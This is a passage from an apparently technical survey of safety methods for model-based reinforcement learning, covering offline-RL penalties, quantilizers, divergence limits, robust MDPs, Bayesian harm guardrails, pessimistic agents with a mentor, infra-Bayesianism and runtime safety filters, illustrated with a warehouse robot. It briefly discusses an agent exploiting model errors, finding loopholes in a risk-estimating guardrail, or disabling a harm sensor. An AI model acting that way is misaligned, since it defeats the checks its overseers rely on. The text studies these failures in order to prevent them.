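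Both methods have been tested on D4RL, a collection of recorded runs by simulated walking robots. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

| Robot and source of the recordings | Imitation | Model without penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
| Hopper, whole training history | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
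| Hopper, partly trained policy and expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy and expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |

Yu and colleagues' penalty improved the average score on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception is the dataset in the third row, where the penalized policy did much worse than plain imitation. According to the theorem, the penalized policy should do about as well as the policy that produced the recordings if u is small along that policy's path. Either the estimate of u or the optimizer must have fallen well short of what the theorem assumes.

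A policy trained with the penalty can still go beyond the behavior in the log. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favor jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, and the penalized policy averaged 4,017.

Kidambi and colleagues also checked directly whether the policy exploited the model. During training, the policy's score in their pessimistic model never rose far above its real return. Without the HALT state, performance in three of four tasks could collapse after a few hundred training steps. These results are encouraging for average return, but the experiments didn't measure the probability of a rare accident.

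### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement among the networks shows where the log leaves their predictions undetermined, but not whether those predictions match reality. If every network models the slick loading dock as ordinary floor, their predictions about the dock will agree and all be wrong.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related failure in Dreamer, a family of world models that predict compressed codes instead of images. Disagreement between the networks captured the uncertainty of individual predictions but did not reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long simulation. The simulated runs tended to drift towards codes that were common in the training data. The networks agreed more on those codes, so a penalty based on disagreement would shrink even as the simulation became less accurate.

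Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, deliberately produced such a case. They trained a Dreamer model on 1,500 runs of a simple simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. A safety filter that relied on an ensemble let the car hit an obstacle. The filter's uncertainty score stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the zone than outside. The networks had learned the old dynamics, and their training data contained no examples of the dynamics changing.

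Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and bases its safety check on the worst state within that radius. In the car test, the error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it clear.

Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings they used for a simulated robot arm, the limit is about 32% of the steps in a 1,000-step run, with 95% confidence, and a harmful step could easily be among them. The theorem also assumes that deployed runs resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's own interventions can break that assumption. Cao and Bansal say their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

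Ensembles were somewhat useful in these tests. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the model in the robot-arm simulation, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, although it often stalled the arm and left the task unfinished. On a real arm with delayed camera images, the ensemble filter responded too little, and the best of the older filters rescued half as many failing runs as the new one. Hansen and Wang's warning signals, one of which measures disagreement between repeated predictions, also tracked errors well in familiar simulated tasks. Disagreement is therefore useful evidence of error, but it can't serve as the upper limit that the theorems require.

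### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Developers can also limit how far the policy departs from behaviour they already trust, without having to estimate the model's error. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple way to do this, called a **quantilizer**. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

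Suppose the warehouse has a base distribution D, which gives the probability that an experienced operator would choose each possible plan for a shift. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 ranks the plans by their score in the world model. It keeps the top-scoring plans that together make up 1% of D's probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to D. No plan's probability can then be more than 100 times what it was under D. If c(a) is the real expected cost of plan a, and no cost is negative, then

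E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = E_D[c] / q

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. The world model affects only the ranking, so the bound holds whatever the model's errors are. An earlier section used a similar limit on ratios to compare a model with reality, whereas this one compares two ways of choosing plans in the same real world.

If the operators' plans topple a pod in one shift out of 100,000, the quantilizer topples one in at most one shift out of 1,000. It reaches this limit if the model overrates every dangerous plan and so puts them all in the top 1%. A maximizer with the same model could choose a plan that is certain to topple a pod.

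Restricting the policy makes it safer but reduces its performance. Suppose the plans' scores in the model are normally distributed under D, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Fraction q | Average score in the model | Largest possible risk per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 80.0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 85.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 88.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 90.1 | 1 in 100 |

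Each tenfold increase in the risk limit yields a smaller gain than the last. MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost guarantee. If any plan could be costly, the only way to keep the expected cost within 100 times the base cost is to cap each plan's probability at 100 times its base probability. Under that cap, a policy scores highest by giving the best plan as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on, as quantilization does.

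All of this depends on the base distribution, as MIRI stresses. By the rule of three, the owners need about 300,000 shifts without an accident to show that the base risk is at most one in 100,000 per shift. They would need 300 million to show that the 0.01-quantilizer's risk is at most one in a million per shift. Records from a warehouse with a long history of human driving may provide some of this evidence, but no such records exist for a new kind of machine.

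### Many decisions in a row

The factor of 1/q applies to each use of the quantilizer. Suppose the robot quantilizes every decision with q = 0.1, and the decisions don't affect one another. If the base risk is one in 100,000 per decision, the quantilizer's is at most one in 10,000. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one accident is about 1% for the base and up to 9.5% for the quantilizer. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance is 9.5% for the base and up to 63% for the quantilizer.

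The bound gets far worse when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose a pod falls if and only if the robot takes ten corners in a row at full speed. Operators take each corner at full speed 10% of the time, independently, so they topple a pod this way with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If full speed scores highest under the model, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at every corner, and the pod is certain to fall. The quantilizer can make each choice up to 10 times as likely, so it can make a sequence of ten choices up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

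The owners could quantilize once over whole runs, so that the factor of 10 applies to the whole run. But good and bad choices mostly average out over a run, so the best tenth of the operators' runs are only slightly better than the rest. With 1,000 independent, equally important decisions, this gains about 1/32 as much as quantilizing each decision. If the owners quantilize each decision separately and want the same total factor of 10, they can discard only the worst 0.23% of options each time.

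### Average limits on departure

A quantilizer caps the probability of every plan. Developers often limit an average measure of departure instead, such as the KL divergence between the new policy's runs and the trusted policy's runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution, and a chi-squared divergence of 99. Other policies at the same distance can be much more dangerous. If the trusted policy causes harm in one run out of 100,000, the limits are:

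| Limit on departure | Largest probability of harm per run |
|---|---|
| Probability ratio of at most 100 | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 3.1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 46% |

A KL limit works well if the model's errors about whole runs are normally distributed under the trusted policy. A KL divergence of K can then raise the average error by at most √(2K) standard deviations, or about 3 for K = 4.6. The limit fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

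Suppose the model overrates one kind of run by a million points, and the trusted policy produces such a run with probability 10⁻¹². A new policy that raises this probability to 0.001 scores 1,000 points higher in the model, all from model error, at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the trusted policy. If the model overrates another kind of run by 10¹² points, and the trusted policy produces it with probability 10⁻²⁴, raising that probability to one in a million adds a million points at a KL divergence of about 0.00004. If the pattern continues, an optimizer can gain any number of points from model error within any KL limit.

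The chi-squared divergences in these two cases are about 10⁶ and 10¹², so a chi-squared limit rules both out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy exceeds the average under the trusted one by at most √(χ² · variance), where the variance is that of the error under the trusted policy. To use this bound, we need the variance to be finite and known. It is finite in the warehouse, where no error in value can exceed 100, but heavy tails can make it infinite when losses have no maximum.

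Developers can also limit the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy from the trusted policy's, which limits the model's average error along the new policy's path. If the average TV error along the trusted policy's path is ε, the average along the new path is at most ε + √(χ² · ε(1−ε)). In the loading dock example, where ε was 0.0001, a divergence of 0.01 allows an average error of 0.0011 and a value gap of about 11 points. A divergence of 1 allows an average error of about 0.01, which makes the bound on the value gap useless.

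A limit of 0.01 leaves the new policy little room to change. The robot could double its time in an area that made up 1% of the recordings, but then it could change almost nothing else. The limit is also hard to check. Developers can compare two policies' action probabilities exactly, but before deployment they know the new policy's occupancy only in the model, so the check can be wrong if the model is wrong about where the robot goes.

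### A game between the model and a policy

The methods so far leave the model as it is. Dann and colleagues want to correct it where a policy could exploit it, and they describe this as a game. One player picks the policy with the largest gap between its real and its predicted value. The other player picks the model that makes this largest gap as small as possible:

min over models P̂ of max over policies π of |V(π) − V̂(π)|

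If the model player got the largest gap down to 1 point, no optimized policy could lose more than 2 points to model error.

Searching all policies for the worst gap is difficult, so Dann and colleagues turn it into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They keep the real environment but replace the reward with the model's one-step error. The value of a policy in this new problem is the total model error along its real path. If predicted values change by at most L per unit of distance between states, the exact formula for the value gap gives

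max |V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ γL · max Σ d(s, a) · W(s, a)

where d is the policy's real occupancy, W is the Wasserstein error, and each maximum is over all policies. Any standard learning algorithm can look for the policy on the right. To estimate W, Dann and colleagues train a critic, a network that learns to score real next states higher than predicted ones. The gap between the two average scores measures the error.

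They call this result a duality, but it is only an upper bound, so it holds in one direction. A policy can encounter many errors that don't change its value. In their example of a television showing static, an error-seeking policy might spend its time watching the static.

The search also takes place in the real environment. In a version of the method with TV error, driving down the ramp at full speed would earn the maximum reward of 1, so the error-seeking robot would learn to do it. The owners would want to run this search with empty pods and nobody nearby, and would have to assume that an empty pod behaves enough like a full one.

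### What the game guarantees

A theorem by Dann and colleagues bounds the value gap for every policy, but it assumes that the collected data cover all the policies' paths up to a coverage constant κ. The theorem doesn't prove that the search achieves a good κ.

Another theorem covers a version of the game in which a sampler picks the situations with the largest errors and is penalized by β times its KL divergence from a fixed starting distribution. If both players use methods whose average regret shrinks to zero, their average choices approach an equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the model's average error along any path is at most v + β · KL, where v is the value of the game and KL measures how far the path's occupancy is from the starting distribution. For a robot that works only at the loading dock, which makes up one part in 10,000 of the starting distribution, the KL divergence is ln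 10,000, or about 9.2. The bound is then v + 9.2β, whereas the ordinary coverage argument multiplies the average error by 10,000. This is a large improvement if v is small, but that requires some available model to be accurate wherever the sampler samples, and neural networks are not guaranteed to have shrinking regret.

Dann and colleagues measured prediction error in five simulated control tasks. The initial data underrepresented difficult situations, such as contact with the ground or joints hitting their limits. Their method reduced the error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. The average error fell in four tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 in the fifth, a pendulum, where the model became worse at predicting easy situations. The comparison model learned only from the initial data, so some of the improvement may simply come from having new data.

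In a second experiment, both methods had a million real steps. The comparison method collected its data with a policy that maximized reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished model, with no penalty for uncertainty. Policies trained in their model came close to the best possible real return in all four tasks, while those trained in the other model failed in three. This is better evidence that looking for errors helps. But the experiments took place in simulators, where a bad action does no damage, and they measured return instead of accidents.

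Hansen and Wang look for the model's errors without using a critic. Their agent plans 32 steps ahead in the model, chooses the plan with the strongest warning signals, and carries out the first 16 steps in the simulator before planning again. This search can miss errors in predictions that the model makes with high confidence.

### Repair by comparison

Collecting real data can be dangerous, so *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using human judgments instead. Most people can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, even if they couldn't program or steer the robot. An annotator sees two imagined transitions and picks the more realistic one, and training then makes that transition more likely under the model. If the model gives the two transitions probabilities p₁ and p₂, the method assumes that an annotator prefers the first with probability p₁/(p₁ +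 p₂).

The question has to be about realism, because someone who judges success might prefer a robot that reaches its goal by going through a wall, and so reinforce the error. RENEW also selects its questions by starting the imagined transitions in states where an ensemble of models disagrees most.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this in small mazes, starting from models trained on only 500 transitions each. In 10×10 mazes, 1,600 targeted comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, targeted comparisons improved the model, but untargeted ones made it worse.

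However, a program that knew the true dynamics made all the comparisons, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles human mistakes. Comparisons also carry little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million of them to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions.

The result is still far from a uniform error of 0.001, because 2.8% of the predictions are wrong and, in these deterministic mazes, a confident wrong prediction has a TV error close to 1. Bhamidipaty and colleagues do not prove a limit on exploitation. They also choose questions based on disagreement among the networks, so they can miss errors that all the networks share.

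Comparisons could even make the model less accurate about rare accidents. In the first section's example, the robot rounds the corner 950 times for every time it topples a pod. To teach the model this ratio, annotators would have to pick the toppling pod as more realistic once in 951 comparisons. If they sensibly pick the more likely outcome every time, training pushes the model's probability of toppling towards zero. The method is therefore better suited to removing impossible events than to estimating the probability of unlikely ones.

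### An adversary that stays close to ordinary play

*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) repairs a world model while restricting the policy that searches for its errors. The model is a 1.3-billion-parameter video model of the game Minecraft. An adversarial policy plays the real game and earns reward when the model predicts the outcome badly. A KL penalty keeps the adversary close to a policy trained on human play. The model then trains on a mixture of ordinary recordings and the failures the adversary found, with priority for those it still predicts badly.

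For comparison, Güzel and colleagues gave another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on runs by the human-like policy alone. They tested both models on failures that other adversaries had found. PROWL's error was up to 8.9% lower on a measure that compares the motion in the predicted video with the real motion. On three Minecraft tasks that were new to the model, a version with a weaker penalty had 4% lower error overall and 7% lower error on the hardest tenth of the clips. The gains are modest, and each setting had only one training run.

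When Güzel and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the adversary learned to swing the camera around wildly. This produced large prediction errors but little that was useful to learn from, and the adversary found none of the 27 new combinations of actions that the other adversaries discovered.

PROWL has no theorem, and its penalty is designed to leave some errors in place. The adversary looks for failures near human play, but a policy optimized in the finished model can move away from it. To benefit fully from the repair, developers would have to keep the deployed policy close to human play as well. A KL limit alone would still be a weak safeguard, because it lets the policy make a very rare kind of run much more common.

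## Guarantees over a set of possible worlds

The methods in the last section start from one world model and then add penalties, restrictions or repairs. Developers can instead keep every model that the evidence allows and judge a policy by how it does in the worst of them. If reality matches one of those models, the policy does at least as well in reality as in that worst case. A flaw in one model no longer helps an optimizer, because the policy's score comes from the model where it does worst.

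### Robust decision processes

A robust Markov decision process has an **uncertainty set** P(s, a) for every state s and action a. It contains every next-state distribution that the developers still consider possible. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, treat planning with such sets as a game against an opponent, "nature", who always picks the worst distribution available. The best worst-case value then satisfies

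V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning, with an added minimum. A computer can solve it the usual way, by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side.

Suppose the warehouse robot can use the main aisle or a shortcut. No pod has ever toppled on either route, so the fitted model gives toppling a probability of 0 on both. The upper limits in the table come from the rule of three, and the last row comes from the robust equation with γ = 0.99.

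| | Main aisle | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per second | 0.9 | 1 |
| Seconds driven without an accident | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Upper limit on toppling, per second | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Value in the fitted model | 90 | 100 |
| Worst-case value | 89.1 | 77.1 |

An ordinary planner picks the shortcut, and a robust one picks the main aisle. If the shortcut is safe, the robot loses 10 points by taking the main aisle. The same sets also bound the probability of harm. Over 1,000 seconds, the risk of toppling a pod is at most 9.5% in the main aisle and 95% on the shortcut.

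The result depends on how developers build the sets. Iyengar mainly uses the set of all distributions p with KL(p‖p̂) below some limit, where p̂ is the observed frequencies. This is a serious drawback for rare harms, because the divergence is infinite for any p that allows an outcome missing from the data. If no accident has occurred, every world in the set gives accidents zero probability. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Nilim and El Ghaoui, also considers sets that limit KL(p̂‖p) instead, which do allow unseen outcomes. With a limit of (ln 20)/n after n accident-free trials, such a set allows the same accident probabilities as the rule of three.

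Iyengar also analyses sets based on the L1 distance. If each set contains every transition distribution within a TV distance of 0.001 of the model, the worst case is the small leak from the simulation lemma, in which 0.001 of probability moves to the toppled state every second. A policy worth 100 in the model then has a worst-case value of 91.0. Robust planning therefore improves on a uniform error bound only where data or other knowledge make the sets smaller.

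Every set also has to contain the true distribution for its state-action pair. In the toy warehouse with 5,000 state-action pairs, if each set has a 95% chance of containing the true distribution, about 250 will miss it. For 95% confidence that none miss, each set needs about 99.999% confidence.

### Nature chooses separately in each state

The robust equation assumes that the choice of transition probabilities in one state doesn't restrict the choices in any other state or at any later time. Iyengar calls this **rectangularity**. Without it, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is likely to exist.

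Iyengar shows how unrealistic the assumption can be with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its color. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportions. But rectangularity allows one mix of blue and green for the announcement and another for the reveal, so the chance of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1. In the warehouse, the owners may know that the north or the south aisles are slippery, but not both, yet a rectangular set includes a warehouse where both are.

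This adds worlds without removing any, so the guarantee still holds but may be needlessly cautious. Iyengar proves that for a policy that always acts the same way in the same state, it makes no difference whether nature chooses once for each state and action or chooses again at every visit. A policy that learns from experience could do better if nature chooses only once.

In Iyengar's experiments with random stopping problems, robust policies built for 95% confidence earned about 15% less than ordinary policies in the fitted model, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Robust policies are chosen to do well in the worst case, so their small loss in the fitted model is the more informative result. Robust planning took about twice as long as ordinary planning with 500 states and about five times as long with 2,000.

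Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that this research assumes transition probabilities are roughly known everywhere, which would require observing every failure the policy is supposed to avoid. Developers can avoid this requirement by treating every transition distribution as possible for an untried action. The robust policy then avoids the action, much as Kidambi and colleagues' policy avoids the HALT state, but it never collects data on whether the action is safe.

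### The cautious but plausible hypothesis

A robust set treats all its members alike, however well they fit the evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use Bayesian probabilities to decide which worlds to take seriously. They propose a guardrail that checks each action beforehand and rejects it if the probability of harm may be too high. Harm is a variable H that is either 0 or 1, separate from the reward. Each hypothesis about the world, called a theory, assigns every action in every situation a probability that H = 1.

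Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee whose members' views all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the other members can pull the result below the correct estimate. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail also has to account for their posterior probabilities.

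Suppose the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution, the theories all make different predictions, and the true theory has a prior probability above zero. The true theory's posterior probability then converges to 1. For each action, the guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the harm probability under this theory is never lower than the true harm probability.

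To prove this, let the true theory have posterior w* and harm probability h*, and let the cautious theory have posterior w and harm probability h. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, w*h ≥ wh ≥ w*h*, and dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed for the true theory to reach the highest posterior.

When an agent chooses its own actions, its data are dependent, and they may never distinguish a false theory from the true one if both make the same predictions along the agent's path. The guardrail therefore keeps a set of theories. It ranks theories by posterior probability and includes each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory stays in the set forever. When it does,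 the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to an action is an upper bound on the true probability, at every step and for every action.

### Why the true theory keeps its weight

Let w be the true theory's current posterior. After an observation z, Bayes' rule multiplies 1/w by M(z)/P(z), where P(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and M(z) is its average probability under all theories, weighted by their posteriors. The true theory generates the observations, so the expected value of this ratio is

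Σ P(z) · M(z)/P(z) = Σ M(z) ≤ 1

where the sums run over observations that the true theory allows. So 1/w never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to make money on. A result called Ville's inequality says that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value with probability at most δ. With 95% probability, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below 5% of its prior.

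Cohen and Hutter use the same argument and note that it holds for any policy. An optimizer can't make the true theory lose its weight by choosing misleading actions, except with probability δ.

### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose the ramp's surface is rough, worn or slick. The robot can learn about it by driving down slowly and recording whether a wheel slips.

| | Rough | Worn | Slick |
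|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip on a slow descent | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that a fast descent topples the pod | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| Prior | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Posterior after 10 slow descents with 2 slips | 53% | 41% | 5.5% |
| Posterior after 100 slow descents with 20 slips | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.003% |

The owners want 95% confidence whichever hypothesis is true. The smallest prior is 10%, so α must be just under 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. After 10 descents, all three hypotheses are still in the set, and the upper bound on the risk of a fast descent is 50%. The posterior average is only 3.6%, so a guardrail that used it would allow the descent for an owner who accepts risks of up to 5%. After 100 descents, the slick hypothesis drops out and the upper bound falls to 2%.

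Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that needs no ranking. It equals the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. After 100 descents on a worn ramp, the bound is 130%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

The example works because slow descents carry information about fast ones. If wheels slipped equally often on all three surfaces, the posteriors would always equal the priors, and the limit would stay at 50%.

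The limit also applies to each action separately, so the owners still need a risk budget for the whole run, like the one in Goodall and Belardinelli's shield.

### An exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent knows which of ten features each arm has, but has to learn which features earn reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. There are 1,024 possible combinations of features that earn reward, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Seeking higher rewards therefore makes an explosion more likely.

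Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. The version that knew the true combination kept deaths near zero when it rejected all but very small risks, but many agents died when it allowed risks of up to 10% per step. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would be fatal in about 93% of episodes. With a guardrail that used the posterior average, no agents died at strict thresholds, but many died at loose ones.

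The cautious guardrail's performance depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and deaths were frequent. At these high values, it also usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%. In between, it did about as well as the simple average, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. With a prior of 1/1,024 for the truth, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, so the theorem applies only where the guardrail rejects almost every action, which makes it close to useless. The experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show an advantage over averaging in practice.

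### What the harm bound takes for granted

*The true theory must have a prior above zero.* Bengio and colleagues give an example in which an observer of a fair coin considers only two theories, such as 70% heads and 30% heads. The observer's posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If one false theory is closer to the truth than the rest, the posterior concentrates on it when the data are independent, but only because it predicts best overall. The model from the first section would predict very well overall despite halving the chance of toppling.

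The prior probability of the true world also matters. If describing the true world takes 100 bits, a natural prior for it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². An α that small can keep many strange theories in the set, including some under which ordinary actions are deadly. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem.

*The theories must represent harm correctly.* Suppose a tilt sensor records falls. One theory defines harm as a pod falling, and another defines it as the sensor recording a fall. While the sensor works, the two make identical predictions, so data can't favor the right one. If the robot topples a pod where the sensor fails, the data favor the wrong one. With a small enough α, both probably stay in the set until the first failure. If the right theory also counts disabling the sensor as harm, the guardrail can prevent the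 robot from disabling it.

*The guarantee depends on being able to compute the posterior.* Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate it and to find the cautious theory quickly. But these networks will make errors, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Finding such loopholes would be another case of model exploitation, in which the exploited model is the guardrail.

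### Traps and a mentor

Slow descents made it possible to learn about the ramp without risk, but sometimes the only informative experiment is dangerous. A **trap** is a mistake the agent can't undo, and so can't learn from in time.

Suppose there are two possible warehouses. In one, the ramp is safe at full speed and the best policy is worth 100. In the other, the first fast descent topples the pod, and the best policy is a cautious one worth 80. The robot can tell them apart only by trying a fast descent. If it tries one at once, it loses 79 points in the dangerous warehouse. If it never tries, it loses 20 in the safe one. If it tries with probability q, the expected losses are 79q and 20(1−q), and the larger of these is at least about 16. Waiting before the attempt doesn't help, because it shifts the two losses in the same proportions. Therefore no learning method can guarantee a small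 loss in both warehouses, however much computing power it has.

Cohen and Hutter deal with traps by giving the agent a mentor, such as a human operator, who can choose an action whenever the agent asks. The agent has a posterior over a countable set of world models. It takes the most probable models until their combined posterior exceeds β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and estimates the value the mentor would achieve. It asks if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0.

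Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before. For an event E, the probability of this is at least

1 − (1−β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior of the true world and c depends on how complicated E is. Nobody has to define E or tell the agent about it.

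The proof uses an imaginary world that behaves exactly like the real one until E happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. It resembles the hell world in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but here it prevents harm. Until E happens, both worlds make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays fixed at c. The true world probably keeps its weight, so the imaginary one does too. With β close enough to 1, the imaginary world then stays among the models that the agent considers. Any action that would cause E therefore has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor.

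The theorem requires extreme pessimism. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. The theorem also protects only against first occurrences, so once an operator has toppled a pod, the guarantee no longer covers toppling pods. The agent avoids unprecedented good events as well as bad ones. Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. They also say that the agent is tractable only for very simple sets of models. Like the harm bound, the theorem requires the true world to be in the set.

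### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

That requirement is hard to meet. The warehouse contains people, other machines and the robot itself, and the robot's computer can't hold a complete model of a warehouse that includes that computer. Theorists call this problem non-realizability. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes **infra-Bayesianism**, which she developed with Alex Appel, as a mathematical framework for dealing with it.

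In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe the world only partially. In the simplest version, it is a **credal set**, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Such a hypothesis might specify how often pods topple at each speed and leave the workers' movements unspecified. One of these partial descriptions then has to be true of the world, which is a much easier condition to meet than a complete description being true. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves unspecified. A robust decision process does this for a single known set, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent also has to learn which set is right.

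The guarantee is therefore modest. Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, a detour earns an average of 80 per run and the direct route averages between 70 and 100, depending on the workers. The detour has the best worst-case average, so a successful learner must earn about 80 per run in the long term. It doesn't have to match the direct route, even if the workers are helpful and that route earns 95.

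*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies repeated choices of this kind. It gives an efficient algorithm for hypotheses made of linear equations about average outcomes. The algorithm's total shortfall over T choices grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can improve much on √T, and several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard. In these problems every option remains available after a bad choice, so there are no traps.

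*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes problems with several states, in which a hypothesis can be very incomplete. In one class, each hypothesis makes a prediction for only one recommended action in each state. In the ramp example, such a hypothesis could guarantee some level of return from driving slowly without predicting anything about driving fast.

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a robot is in one of two possible worlds, and a warning light shows green with probability 90% in world 1 and 10% in world 2. On red, the robot stops and earns 80. On green, it can take a bold action, worth 100 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, or a timid one, worth 60 in both. Before the robot sees the light, the bold plan is worth 98 in world 1 and 72 in world 2, and the timid plan is worth 62 and 78 in those worlds. The bold plan has the better worst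 case, 72 against 62. If the light turns green and the robot no longer counts what it would have earned on red, the worst cases become 0 for the bold action and 60 for the timid one, so it switches to the timid action.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal. To score each world after seeing green, the robot multiplies the value of the green branch by the probability of green in that world, then adds the expected value of the branch that didn't happen, which is 8 in world 1 and 72 in world 2. The scores are then the same as before the light, so the robot keeps to its plan. Rectangularity instead prevents the reversal by letting nature choose a new world after the light, which makes the timid plan better from the start.

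Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems without states. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents. It also did well when the outcome depended on someone's prediction of its policy, as when drivers anticipate how a self-driving car will behave. The simulation lemma excludes such cases because it assumes fixed dynamics. But these problems are far simpler than those a robot with cameras would face. The framework also limits only the loss of reward, so the designers still have to make the reward reflect harm.

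### A set that widens with observed errors

Cao and Bansal build a much simpler set while the robot is running. Their safety filter, described in the last section, uses recent errors to set a radius around the Dreamer model's next predicted code and checks the worst code within that radius. If that code's safety score is too low, a backup policy takes over.

The radius is a quantile of the errors so far, and the filter adjusts the quantile level after each error. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the level rises by 4 percentage points if the error was larger than the radius and falls by 1 point if it was smaller, so the rises and falls balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. The filter starts with the largest radius allowed, which Cao and Bansal set from separate calibration runs.

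In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the model had only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other filters'. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the model, the new filter had the highest success rate but not the fewest failures.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings under three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in all. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and the ensemble filter prevented many of the failures, while the other two prevented few. The new filter had its clearest advantage when camera images were delayed. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, twice as long as the others but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

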